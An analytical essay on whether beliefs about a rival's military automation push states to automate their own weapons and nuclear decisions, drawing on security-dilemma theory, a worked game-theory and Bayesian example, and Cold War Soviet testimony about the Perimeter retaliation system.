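# How beliefs about a rival's AI autonomy push states toward automating their own decisions

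## What does it mean for a state to automate a military decision?

A state automates a military decision, or delegates it, when it gives a machine the power to make a decision that a person used to make. The practice is old. Machines have handled many of the tasks around nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and armies have for decades fielded air-defence batteries that can fire without an operator's approval. More recently, programs that learn patterns from data, rather than follow a programmer's rules, have become able to pick out a vehicle in a drone's video feed or draft options for a commander.

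A government that thinks its adversary lets machines decide may fear that its own officers and leaders will be too slow, and hand some of their decisions to machines too. The adversary may see this and automate more. Whether states behave this way is an open question, and it is hard even to pose without specifying which part of a decision a state has handed over and what exactly it believes about the other side.

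### The steps of a decision

The word "decision" oversimplifies what armed forces do. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes the use of a nuclear weapon as the end of a long process that runs through many connected systems, more than a hundred of which belong to the US Air Force alone. People tend to picture it as a single choice by a head of state.

Engineers who study how people work with machines have cut up such processes before. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers can automate four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For weapons it helps to split the choice of an action in two, since advising a commander to fire and giving permission to fire are very different powers. That makes five steps:

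- Detecting: a sensor picks up an object or a signal.
- Identifying: a person or a program works out what it is, and whose.
- Recommending: a person or a program proposes a response.
- Authorising: a person or a program gives permission to use force.
- Executing: the order goes out and the weapon travels to its target.

Patriot, the American system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, detects targets by radar and lets its crew automate identification and firing separately. Identification can be automatic or manual, and firing can be automatic or semi-automatic. On paper, that allows four ways of dividing the work. For example, a crew could let the computer label the tracks on the screen but keep the firing decision for itself, or label the tracks by hand and let the computer fire. John Hawley, who studied Patriot for the US Army, wrote for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017)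 that the operator is still very much in charge in semi-automatic mode, but that automatic mode is quite different. One of the contractor's engineers told him that its firing logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down ballistic missiles. Patriot is not unusual in being automated. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) lists the automated features of 28 air-defence systems.

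*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) shows that nuclear forces have automated almost everything around the authorising step. Early-warning networks use software to detect possible missiles and alert the officers on watch. During the Cold War the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a computer program to advise leaders when they would need to strike first. In 1968 the US Strategic Air Command introduced a system for sending emergency orders to its forces. A person had to start it, but it could then send the orders even if an attack destroyed the command centres. After the Cold War, Washington and Moscow took their missiles off their wartime targets, but both reportedly kept the ability to restore those targets in about ten seconds. In all these examples, people still made the decision to launch.

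Newer software seems to be entering the systems around nuclear command first. In September 2025, Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state meant to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal launch procedures. He thought its use in neighbouring systems, such as intelligence and surveillance, was almost certain. The head of US Strategic Command had told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would help speed up decisions while people kept the authority to make them.

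It is more useful to ask which step of a nuclear decision a state has automated, and what the people at the next step can still do about it, than to ask whether the state "has automated" its nuclear decisions. Sometimes those people can do very little. At the start of the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues recount that in both cases the operators had the final say over firing but trusted a wrong signal from their own system, so the signal in effect determined the decision. Army investigators attributed this partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence that it is wrong.

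### Where the person stands

A system has a human in the loop if it needs a person's approval before it acts, and a human on the loop if it acts unless a person stops it. Decision-support software warns, sorts or recommends but leaves the decision to a person, so it has a human in the loop, at least formally.

American policy instead distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon may find, identify and rank targets and time the shot, provided that an operator has selected the target or the specific group of targets. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further operator input. This category includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who supervises the weapon and can override it.

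The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though many people think it does. Before the 2023 revision, the think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy. Horowitz, who had overseen the policy at the Pentagon, listed the supposed requirement among the myths about it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Yet in 2026 the news outlet NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published a Pentagon statement that under this same directive an operator "has always been in the loop". In June 2026 the White House announced an order for an updated version in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, but no new text seems to be public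 as of early December. A foreign analyst who wants to know what American rules require therefore has to choose between the published directive and an official account that does not match it.

The remaining terms come from nuclear strategy. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Launch on warning means launching nuclear missiles on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has landed, which can leave leaders only minutes to decide. Pre-delegation means giving subordinates authority in advance to use weapons under set conditions; by extension, a state can give that authority to a machine. A state that believes it responds too slowly can save time through launch on warning or pre-delegation to officers and still leave every decision to people.

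### Four beliefs about a rival

Talk of an AI arms race tends to run together four things that a government may believe about its rival:

- The rival's weapons are fast.
- The rival has automated its decisions.
- The rival has threatened automatic retaliation.
- The rival is ahead in AI.

Strictly speaking, only the belief that the rival has automated its decisions is about autonomy. The others can be true without it, and vice versa.

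Speed is the property most easily confused with autonomy. A hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way, shortens the defender's warning time however long a president takes to decide to launch it. A slow weapon may need no one's approval to attack a target. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and attack enemy radars on its own in the early 1990s, long before the current wave of AI. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, accepts that fast missiles could frighten states in similar ways, but thinks AI differs because its speed comes with overconfidence and with handing judgment to an algorithm.

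A threat of automatic retaliation may be a bluff. A state facing a stronger opponent might announce that an attack on its homeland defences will automatically trigger a nuclear response, hoping to deter such an attack without building a system to carry out the threat. The Soviet Union, by contrast, reportedly built Perimeter, a semi-automatic retaliation system, and did not tell the Americans.

A rival with a lead in AI may use it for something other than automating decisions. Nuclear planners worry a good deal about surveillance. Software that could sift sensor data well enough to find mobile missile launchers, or submarines at sea, would threaten a state's second-strike capability even if people on the other side still gave every order. Horowitz doubts that this will be easy, because launchers move between being sighted and being attacked, and it is hard to track anything in the ocean.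 If it did work, the direct remedy would be to hide the launchers better or build more of them.

These differences affect what counts as evidence. If a state shortens its launch procedures after its rival tests a hypersonic missile, it is reacting to a fast weapon, and its reaction doesn't support the idea that states automate because they think others have. Some of the best-known arguments in this field combine fear of automated decisions with fear of speed itself. Horowitz, for example, suggests that fear of faster conventional war, driven by AI, could push states toward launch on warning and pre-delegation. States could adopt either policy without automating any decisions.

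### The chain

With the beliefs apart, the claim to be tested comes out narrower than "AI makes war faster". It has four links:

1. A state believes that its rival has delegated military decisions to machines.
2. It concludes that human decisions on its own side will be too slow, or too vulnerable to an attack on the people who make them.
3. It delegates decisions of its own.
4. The rival notices and delegates further.

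The chain can break at any link. A government might believe that its rival has automated and conclude only that the rival has taken a foolish risk. Or it might decide that its own leaders are too exposed, and respond by building deeper bunkers or pre-delegating authority to human commanders. Without the fourth link, one state reacts but no spiral follows, in which each side would see the other's defensive steps as aggressive and respond to them.

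States may also delegate decisions to machines for reasons unrelated to what a rival has automated. Russia's V2U attack drone, which Ukrainian intelligence says can choose and strike targets by itself, can operate where jamming cuts the radio link to a pilot. Horowitz adds that autocrats may like machines because they distrust their own soldiers. When two rivals automate one after the other, each may have had its own reasons, so the order of events alone cannot show that one was reacting to the other. Supporting the causal chain would take evidence that the belief about the rival influenced the decision, such as an official argument based on that belief or an experiment that changes only the belief. For nuclear forces, Horowitz thinks AI is at too early a stage for any empirical verdict.

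The chain can start from a false belief. Imagine that state A wrongly concludes that state B has handed its decisions to fire over to a computer. A automates part of its own response. B's intelligence service detects this, and B now has a real reason to worry. If B then delegates too, A's original belief becomes true, and A's analysts will probably feel that events have proved them right. Horowitz holds that perception, rather than reality, drives national behaviour here. Shanahan likewise warns that the "mere perception" that a state is bringing AI into its nuclear command, or is thinking of reducing human oversight, could be destabilising. These are expert judgments, not findings, but the logic is sound because a government can only act on what it believes.

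### One machine, two settings

Mistakes of this sort are easy to make because autonomy is hard to observe. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not whether the computer in a command post waits for an officer's approval.

The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American arms company, show how hard it can be to tell whether a state has automated a decision. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the drones can recognise and track targets by themselves and could plausibly be classed as autonomous weapons. Anduril has marketed them with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final call on whether to engage, which would put the operator in the loop. The drones could therefore run without human approval, but design choices and operating procedure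 reportedly require it. The Pentagon's directive explicitly allows for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and a rival who photographs or even captures one may not learn which mode its owner means to use in a war.

Whether a weapon acted autonomously can remain unclear even after it has been used in combat. A 2021 United Nations report described how Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacked retreating forces with no data link between operator and weapon. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes this. If the question can stay in dispute after an attack, an intelligence service has a poor chance of judging a system's autonomy before a war begins.

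A command post's level of automation is even harder to observe. A program might propose a response that an officer has to confirm. If the default changes so that the program goes ahead when the officer says nothing within thirty seconds, the officer has moved from in the loop to on the loop, but the room, screens and staff stay the same.

In Horowitz and colleagues' comparison, a state that threatens retaliation is like a driver in a game of chicken, where two cars race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window shows the other driver that swerving is now impossible. A state that automates its retaliation also gives up its flexibility, but because the automation is in software, the state may have no way to show its rival what it has done. If it can't, it gains no deterrence in return. Reassurance is difficult for the same reason.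 A government that has kept people in charge can't prove it by showing its hardware, and even if outsiders found a way to check, the next software update could make their findings out of date.

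## Why might fear of a rival's automation lead a state to automate?

In March 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not hand lethal decisions to machines, except in fields such as cyber and electronic warfare where events move faster than people can react. But he conceded that it might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how best to compete. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, read this as an admission that American restraint may not last. Work gave a rival's actions as the reason American policy might change, and did not argue that machines decide better than officers.

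Strategists disagreed about whether matching a rival's actions makes a state safer decades before anyone applied the question to software. Much the same disagreement applies to automating decisions in response to a rival's automation.

### Spirals and deterrence

States have to protect themselves because no higher authority will do it for them. The forces a state builds for its own protection can usually attack others too, so its neighbours feel less safe and arm in turn, a pattern called the security dilemma. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis set out two accounts of how such rivalries go wrong.

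In the spiral model, both states would accept the status quo. Each knows that its own weapons are defensive and assumes that the other side knows this too, so it takes the other's arming in response as proof of hostility. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives an example from the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any country claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth", apparently without considering that an innocent country might also be afraid.

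The deterrence model (Jervis called it just "deterrence") starts from a real aggressor who doubts that other states have the strength or the will to resist. Their restraint confirms this doubt and encourages the aggressor to attack. According to teaching notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, in both the deterrence model and the spiral model a government chooses a policy because it expects the other side to comply, and gets war instead. The government's mistake in the spiral model is threatening a frightened state, while in the deterrence model it is conciliating a greedy one.

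Now suppose that state B lets software assign its air-defence missiles to targets without waiting for an officer. State A's analysts could read this same evidence in two ways. On the spiral reading, B fears a raid too fast for its crews, and A would do best to reassure it. On the deterrence reading, B is preparing to fight faster than A can respond, and A should show that it can keep up.

The spiral model can apply even when leaders act rationally. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) treats the security dilemma as the model's rational foundation. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, likewise describes a kind of spiral in which a state deliberately and knowingly threatens others in order to secure itself. A government may understand that its own automation will alarm the rival and still go ahead because not automating looks worse.

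### When the dilemma bites

Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether outsiders can tell a defensive force from an offensive one.

He used "offensive advantage" to mean that a state can destroy the other's army and take its territory more easily than it can protect its own. Such a state can't wait for clear evidence of a threat, because the war may be over before it has responded. In 1914 Europe's governments believed that attackers had this advantage and that whoever moved first could wreck the other side's mobilisation. Trench warfare soon proved them wrong, but the belief had already helped to start the war. They didn't believe the same about fleets, because mines, submarines and coastal guns protected ships in port, and both sides began the naval war by preparing to defend themselves.

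A state is most tempted to automate when it thinks the opening minutes of a war will settle the outcome. If drones could destroy an air force on the ground before its commander could respond, the case for letting machines respond is strong. It is weaker if the same raid would only start a long war, because an officer could then take ten minutes to think. Altmann and Sauer expect swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, to favour the attacker, because they are cheap, risk no soldiers and can come from many directions at once. That forecast could be badly wrong, as military planners' faith in the offensive was in 1914.

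Some researchers also dispute that a greater offensive advantage always makes things worse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) model two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In this model, states do best when defence is easy, but as attack gets easier their welfare falls and then rises, so they do worst somewhere in the middle. If that is right, a partial shift towards fast, automated attack could do more damage than a complete one.

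Jervis used missile submarines to illustrate how defensive weapons can be distinguished from offensive ones. One side's submarine missiles are poor weapons against the other side's submarines, so each side can build as many as it likes without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. Land-based missiles can destroy each other, so each new one is a threat to the other side. Some automated weapons resemble the submarines. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, for example, doesn't threaten anyone who isn't attacking the ship. But software that coordinates a thousand drones or speeds orders through a command network helps both attack and defence.

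The second kind of delegation comes close to the worst of Jervis's four combinations, which he called "doubly dangerous". In that combination, attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive postures look the same, so peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors. He thought Europe before 1914 was the closest historical case. Reassurance would not be simple if defence had the advantage either. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, points out that when defence is much more cost-effective than attack, every state adopts it, so adopting it reveals little about a state's motives.

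### Fear of the other side's fear

Jervis's arms races take years. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, described a faster process in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects *him* to shoot, and so on. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A fight can start even though neither man wants one, because shooting first is an advantage and each knows the other knows it.

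Two states in a crisis face this reciprocal fear if each could disarm the other by striking first. Delegation makes their position worse because people can still exchange messages to reduce the fear, but a program that fires when its sensors report a certain pattern would not respond to them. During the Cuban missile crisis, as Jervis recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried to remove President Kennedy's reason to strike pre-emptively by writing that the Soviets were "of sound mind" and understood that they could not attack the United States successfully. A government that delegates in peacetime has settled in advance how it will act on its fear, and its rival has to take that into account before any crisis starts.

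### A worked example

Governments have long written out choices like this. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared the results of building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain a considerable offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would just be poorer. The memorandum recommended building. Jervis noticed that it left out the possibility that neither side would build, which biased the comparison.

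Here is the same exercise for automation, with all four outcomes. The numbers are invented and represent how much a state values each outcome.

| | Rival keeps human control | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **State keeps human control** | 4 | 0 |
| **State automates** | 3 | 1 |

The state's first choice is for people to make the decisions on both sides. It would rather not automate alone, since machines make mistakes and cost money. Its worst outcome is to rely on slow human decisions against a fast automated rival. Jervis used this order of preferences for the stag hunt, a game in which hunters would all eat best by trapping a stag together, but each will chase a rabbit if he suspects the others are about to.

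Let *p* be the state's estimate of the probability that its rival automates. Keeping human control is worth 4 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p*, or 4 − 4*p*. Automating is worth 3 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*, or 3 − 2*p*. The two options are worth the same when *p* is 0.5, and the state does better to automate when *p* is higher.

The threshold comes from weighing two mistakes. If the state automates and the rival has not, it gets 3 instead of 4. If it keeps people in charge and the rival has automated, it gets 0 instead of 1. Either mistake loses the state 1 point, so it should automate if it thinks the rival probably has. If the second mistake were three times as bad as the first, the state should automate once it put the chance that the rival had automated above one in four.

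The second link of the chain holds in this version even if the state is not aggressive and does not believe that its rival is. The state wants human control on both sides, but it may still automate purely because of what it believes about its rival's automation.

Suppose instead that the payoff from automating alone is 5 rather than 3, because the state could exploit a slower rival. Automating is then worth 5 − 4*p* and not automating is worth 4 − 4*p*, so automating is better by 1 whatever *p* is. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the state's beliefs about its rival no longer affect its choice. It automates even if it is certain that its rival has not, so reassuring it would not change its decision.

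Ruben Brekelmans, as Dutch defence minister, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a state's choice doesn't depend on fear of its rival, though he may well have meant the term more loosely. Jervis adds that if the same states face the choice repeatedly, a prisoner's dilemma behaves much more like a stag hunt, because each state would give up the chance to exploit the other if the other did the same. Each state's choice then depends again on what it expects the other to do.

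### What a secure second strike changes

A state that is slow against a fast rival gets the 0 in the table. Jervis thought that fear of this outcome, in which a state restrains itself and the other side takes advantage, drives the security dilemma more than anything else. States that can survive being taken advantage of can wait to see what their rivals do.

If a state has a secure nuclear second-strike capability, a rival gains little from being faster. Suppose this raises the state's payoff for keeping human control against an automated rival from 0 to 0.8. Keeping human control is then worth 4 − 3.2*p*, and the probability of rival automation above which the state does better by automating rises from 0.5 to 0.83. If the payoff rises above 1, the state does better by keeping human control even when it knows its rival has automated, so no belief about the rival justifies automating.

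Jervis regarded a secure second strike as equivalent to defence having the advantage. It is relatively cheap, both sides can have it at once, and neither has to react quickly when the other arms. He also mentions American analysts of the late 1950s and early 1960s who thought both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. They wanted to raise their opponent's 0 in the table.

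Horowitz and colleagues applied the same reasoning to machines in 2019, arguing that the more a country fears for its ability to retaliate, the more attractive it will find risky automation. It might automate early warning to respond faster, or let machines take over parts of the launch process. They connect this with the always-never dilemma described by Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear accidents: a nuclear force must always be able to launch on order and must never launch without one. Sagan judged it effectively impossible to satisfy both demands. A state that expects to lose its command posts in the first minutes of an attack will worry about being unable to launch, and may accept a greater risk of an unwanted launch.

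Horowitz's 2026 theory centres on a state's confidence in its second strike. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as countries that might find automation more tempting, and thinks the United States is secure enough to keep older, more manual procedures. He interprets Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers the same way, since Russia considers itself weaker in conventional forces. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly suspect that automated nuclear decisions could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

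The theory is a plausible prediction, but Horowitz calls it an empirical question for the years ahead. He also raises the good objection that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders dislike limiting their own options. A military that fears decapitation (an attack on its leaders or on their links to the forces) might in theory want to automate early warning completely, but he thinks this is less likely in practice because militaries increasingly know how such software fails.

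This protection has two further limits. First, the table uses the state's confidence, which can be misplaced. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against very advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to launch. Second, the protection covers only some decisions. An air-defence battery under attack has no second strike to fall back on, so a state could feel little pressure to automate its nuclear launch procedures and still feel strong pressure to automate its batteries.

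### How innocent evidence feeds the fear

Because autonomy is so hard to observe, a state has to go by signs that are merely more likely if its rival has automated.

Suppose that the state in the table starts at *p* = 0.3, well short of its threshold. It then watches the rival hold a military exercise in which units respond remarkably fast. An automated rival would produce such an exercise with probability 0.9. A rival whose people make all the decisions might also do so, if its crews are well drilled or the exercise follows a script, with probability 0.4. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

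0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.27 / 0.55 ≈ 0.49.

After one fast exercise by the rival, the state's estimate of the probability that the rival has automated rises almost to 0.5, the threshold at which the state automates too. A second, independent fast exercise raises the estimate to 0.68, and the state automates, even though the rival may only have trained its crews well.

A human-run force shows two fast exercises in a row with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If two such states watch each other and the same numbers apply to both, the chance that at least one crosses the threshold after two exercises each is about 29%. Once that state has actually automated, the other will see two fast exercises from it with probability 81%, and will then have good grounds for crossing too.

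If the rival is in fact run by humans, however, the evidence usually lowers the state's suspicion. A single slow exercise would cut it from 0.3 to about 0.07, and in the 84% of cases where a human-run rival does not look fast twice in a row, the state ends up less worried than it began. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who restated the spiral model in game theory, applies similar reasoning to states in general in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He argues that rational states can spiral, because a frightened state and a greedy one may take the same step and an observer who can't tell them apart has to grow more suspicious. But rational learning tends towards the truth, so peaceful states should come to trust each other more often than they drift into needless conflict, and a conflict that persists is some evidence that one side really is dangerous.

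If Kydd is right, two states that would both rather keep people in charge will stay in a spiral only if they are unlucky or mishandle the evidence. Intelligence officers might report the one alarmingly fast exercise and not the six ordinary ones. If only the fast ones reach the minister, *p* can only rise. Analysts may also count two exercises by the same unit, using the same script, as independent evidence, when the second adds almost nothing. Jervis adds that leaders who expect wars to be frequent and quick become more ready to see hostility in ambiguous evidence, which amounts to changing the 0.4 and the 0.9 to fit their fear. Inspection could supply better evidence, although in some models more information raises the risk.

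### Why both sides lose when both automate

In the table, each side's payoff is 1 when both automate and 4 when neither does. The cost of the machines and the loss of human judgment explain part of the difference. Altmann and Sauer give another reason, which is how two automated forces interact.

In a severe political crisis, two states might deploy drone swarms close to each other. The controlling software would have to react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, perhaps by firing back before the enemy destroys it. It could mistake sunlight glinting off metal for a rocket flame, or a malfunctioning drone's swerve for an attack. If one swarm attacked in response to such a false sign, the other would then be responding to a real attack. Neither military can test for this beforehand, because it can't rehearse against the enemy's actual software, and a battle may have started before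 an officer understands what is happening.

Their evidence that programs escalate by reacting to one another comes from commerce. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in. The flash crash on the New York Stock Exchange on 6 May 2010 did more harm. Share indices and the shares of important companies collapsed, and high-speed computer trading played an essential part. Circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading automatically, stopped the fall.

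The stock exchange had an authority that could pause trading for everyone at once, but no such authority exists over two hostile states. Either state could build a pause into its own software, but it would then have to accept being the first to stop shooting. Altmann and Sauer argue that human slowness used to serve as a circuit breaker, which states give up when they automate for speed.

The analogy shows that interacting programs can produce results that none of their owners wanted, but not how often armed systems would do so. Traders' programs interact millions of times a day, and swarms will not. Altmann and Sauer also acknowledge that the mechanism requires such systems on both sides. It applies more to automated firing than to automation in general. Horowitz points out that software that recognises a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to think, so two states that automated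 only detection might both gain.

If governments took this danger seriously, it ought to restrain them. Lowering the value of mutual automation from 1 to 0.5 raises the threshold in the original table from 0.5 to 0.67. Lowering the value to −1 makes two automated forces facing each other worse than being the slower side, so no belief justifies automating. If automating alone also has a payoff of 5, the game becomes chicken and the effect of beliefs reverses, so the state automates only if it thinks the rival probably has not.

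Leaders may easily make the opposite error. Horowitz expects people to overestimate new technologies for a time. If enthusiasm leads a government to value mutual automation at 2 instead of 1, its threshold drops to 0.33, and the single fast exercise that raised *p* to 0.49 would put *p* well above it.

### If the rival really is an aggressor

The argument so far has assumed that the rival might be innocent. A proponent of the deterrence model will object that this leaves out the hard case, a rival with the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma. Such a rival gets 5 for automating alone and will automate whatever the other side does, so the correct *p* is close to 1. A state that keeps human control in the hope of setting an example then gets 0, and may also tempt the rival to attack.

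Jervis took this argument seriously. He warned that people alert to the security dilemma are more likely to mistake an aggressor for a frightened state. British leaders in the 1930s had concluded that the First World War was an avoidable spiral, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. That policy would have suited a Germany content with its position. Jervis (2001) repeated in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that conciliation endangers a state whose opponent turns out to be aggressive. He also described a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in exchange for safety, but technology, shifting power or their own demands for security put safety out of reach. Reassurance also fails in this case, even though neither side is greedy.

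However, the deterrence model does not show that a state should answer automation with automation. It requires that an aggressor expect to fail, and a state can ensure this by making itself harder to hurt. Hardened shelters, spare command posts and missiles that survive a first strike all raise the 0 in the table. They help against an aggressor, and if the rival was only frightened, they reduce the state's own need to hurry. These measures must be purely protective because, as Jervis noted, a state that becomes invulnerable through superior strength alarms everyone else.

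A state in a rivalry has to judge whether its opponent is driven by hope of gain or fear of loss, and conduct alone seldom settles this, since either motive can produce the same hostile act. For the Cold War, Jervis turned to the archives. If a security dilemma was at work, private records should show that leaders regretted the contest and saw their own measures as defensive, but feared the other side would take reasonableness for weakness.

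## Did fear of a rival lead to automation in the Cold War?

Few Soviet documents on nuclear command are public. In *False alarms and incidents*, Podvig (2025) calls even the record of Soviet nuclear accidents fragmentary. The best evidence of what Soviet officials privately feared is *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon-funded collection of interviews with retired generals, weapons designers and party officials. The interviewees were speaking from memory to a former enemy, and they contradict one another.

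The Cold War tests the chain only where a state feared its rival's automation rather than its missiles.

### Fear for the leadership

Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for control systems in the Soviet missile forces, told Hines in 1992 that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s he firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first. Most of the signs he listed were weapons, such as additional Minuteman missiles and missiles with multiple warheads.

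In the late 1970s Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in particular, David Hoffman, author of the history *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009). NATO was preparing to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Hermann notes in a study of crisis stability that these could destroy much of the Soviet command system with little or no warning. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, thought their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow, because they couldn't reach most Soviet missiles. By American figures, Moscow was just out of range, but Kataev recalled that Soviet assessments always assumed the opponent's maximum capability.

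The Soviet command system was also weak. A. S. Kalashnikov, a missile and nuclear weapons tester, reported to the General Staff (the Soviet military's highest body) that the United States had eight fully protected command centres and the Soviet Union had none. A single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. He calculated that after an all-out American attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles. Two research institutes estimated 6% and 10%.

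In the worked example's terms, Soviet leaders feared a payoff near 0 even if humans made every American decision. A state with that fear has a reason to automate regardless of what it believes about its rival's software.

### How Perimeter worked

Soviet engineers devised Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, in the 1970s. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, described it publicly in October 1993 after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it. His article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), and a later reference chapter, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, give broadly similar accounts:

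1. In a crisis, the supreme commander authorises retaliation in advance. The General Staff activates the system by sending part of the missiles' unlocking codes to a radio bunker near Moscow.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, using seismic shocks and other effects.
3. Equipment checks whether the bunker still has contact with the General Staff. If it does, the leadership keeps the decision.
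4. If the sensors report explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the officers on duty.
5. The launch order goes out to command rockets, which carry transmitters. They fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the order and the codes.
6. The nuclear missiles receive the signal and launch. Missiles in silos need no action from their local crews.

The Soviet military rehearsed this on 13 November 1984. The General Staff activated the bunker from a simulated war room in Leningrad, and the bunker sent the order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed it to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, which came 40 minutes apart and looked like an ordinary test.

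Perimeter therefore automated detection and execution, but the authorising step is harder to classify. Blair describes a small team that had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", which makes it sound as if the officers exercised no judgement. Klare (2020), in *'Skynet' Revisited*, writes that the system informed launch officers, who were then authorised to retaliate without further instructions. There was a human in the loop if these officers were free to refuse, but their presence was a much weaker safeguard if their orders left them no choice.

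### Was there a fully automatic version?

Four of the men Hines interviewed gave different answers.

| Witness | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | An automatic system is in place, but only a crisis would lead commanders to switch it on. Nobody needs to push a button. |
| Kataev | Central Committee adviser on strategic arms | Leaders lift a block, after which sensors can fire the command rockets. Operational by the early 1980s. |
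| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff officer who wrote on nuclear strategy | The Soviet Union built such a system. Later in the same interview: planners rejected the idea as too dangerous. |
| Viktor Surikov | Missile engineer who said he designed the sensor trigger | The chief of the General Staff, Marshal Akhromeev, rejected it, and it "was never realized". |

Surikov added that Akhromeev had acted on Korobushin's advice. Hines and colleagues point out that Korobushin himself had told them months earlier that the system existed.

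The accounts may conflict partly because they use the word "automatic" differently. A general could call a system automatic because it needs no order from Moscow, even if a crew in a bunker still has to act. That doesn't explain Kataev's version, in which sensors fire each command rocket locally without a crew.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* concludes that the Soviet Union apparently never deployed a version that could launch the command rockets by itself. The original plan would have put leaders on the loop: once they had activated a bunker, it would launch the rockets unless it received an order to stop within a set time. Planners dropped the idea partly because they weren't sure they could stop the program once it was running. The chapter draws much of its account of Soviet command from Blair's later work, so it isn't fully independent of him.

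It seems more likely that people kept the authorising step. If Surikov is right, a Soviet marshal rejected full automation in late 1984 or later, when his country had strong reasons to fear for its command system.

### An American model

Danilevich's testimony comes closest to linking Soviet automation to beliefs about an American system. When Hines asked about Dead Hand, Danilevich replied that the Americans had such a system too: "you had it earlier and we built the same type of system". The American system was the Emergency Rocket Communications System, the 1968 system for sending emergency orders after an attack on the command centres. Danilevich also said that each side used to gauge its progress by the other's successes and failures.

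Korobushin made a similar remark. He listed flying command posts among the signs of a coming American attack, and believed they used a recording of the president's voice to activate launch commands. He said the Soviet Union developed a "similar but better" system in 1977. He called the American system "L-492", but he may have misremembered 494L, the US Air Force's designation for its communications rockets.

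At least two senior Soviet officers believed that the United States had automated part of its launch process, and both connected this with what the Soviet Union built. But the American rockets needed a person to start them, as Danilevich agreed when Hines reminded him. Neither man said that American automation had made Soviet decisions look too slow. Korobushin took the flying command posts as evidence of a planned first strike, although they are also a sensible way to survive a first strike. The Soviet Union may simply have copied a good solution to a problem it already had.

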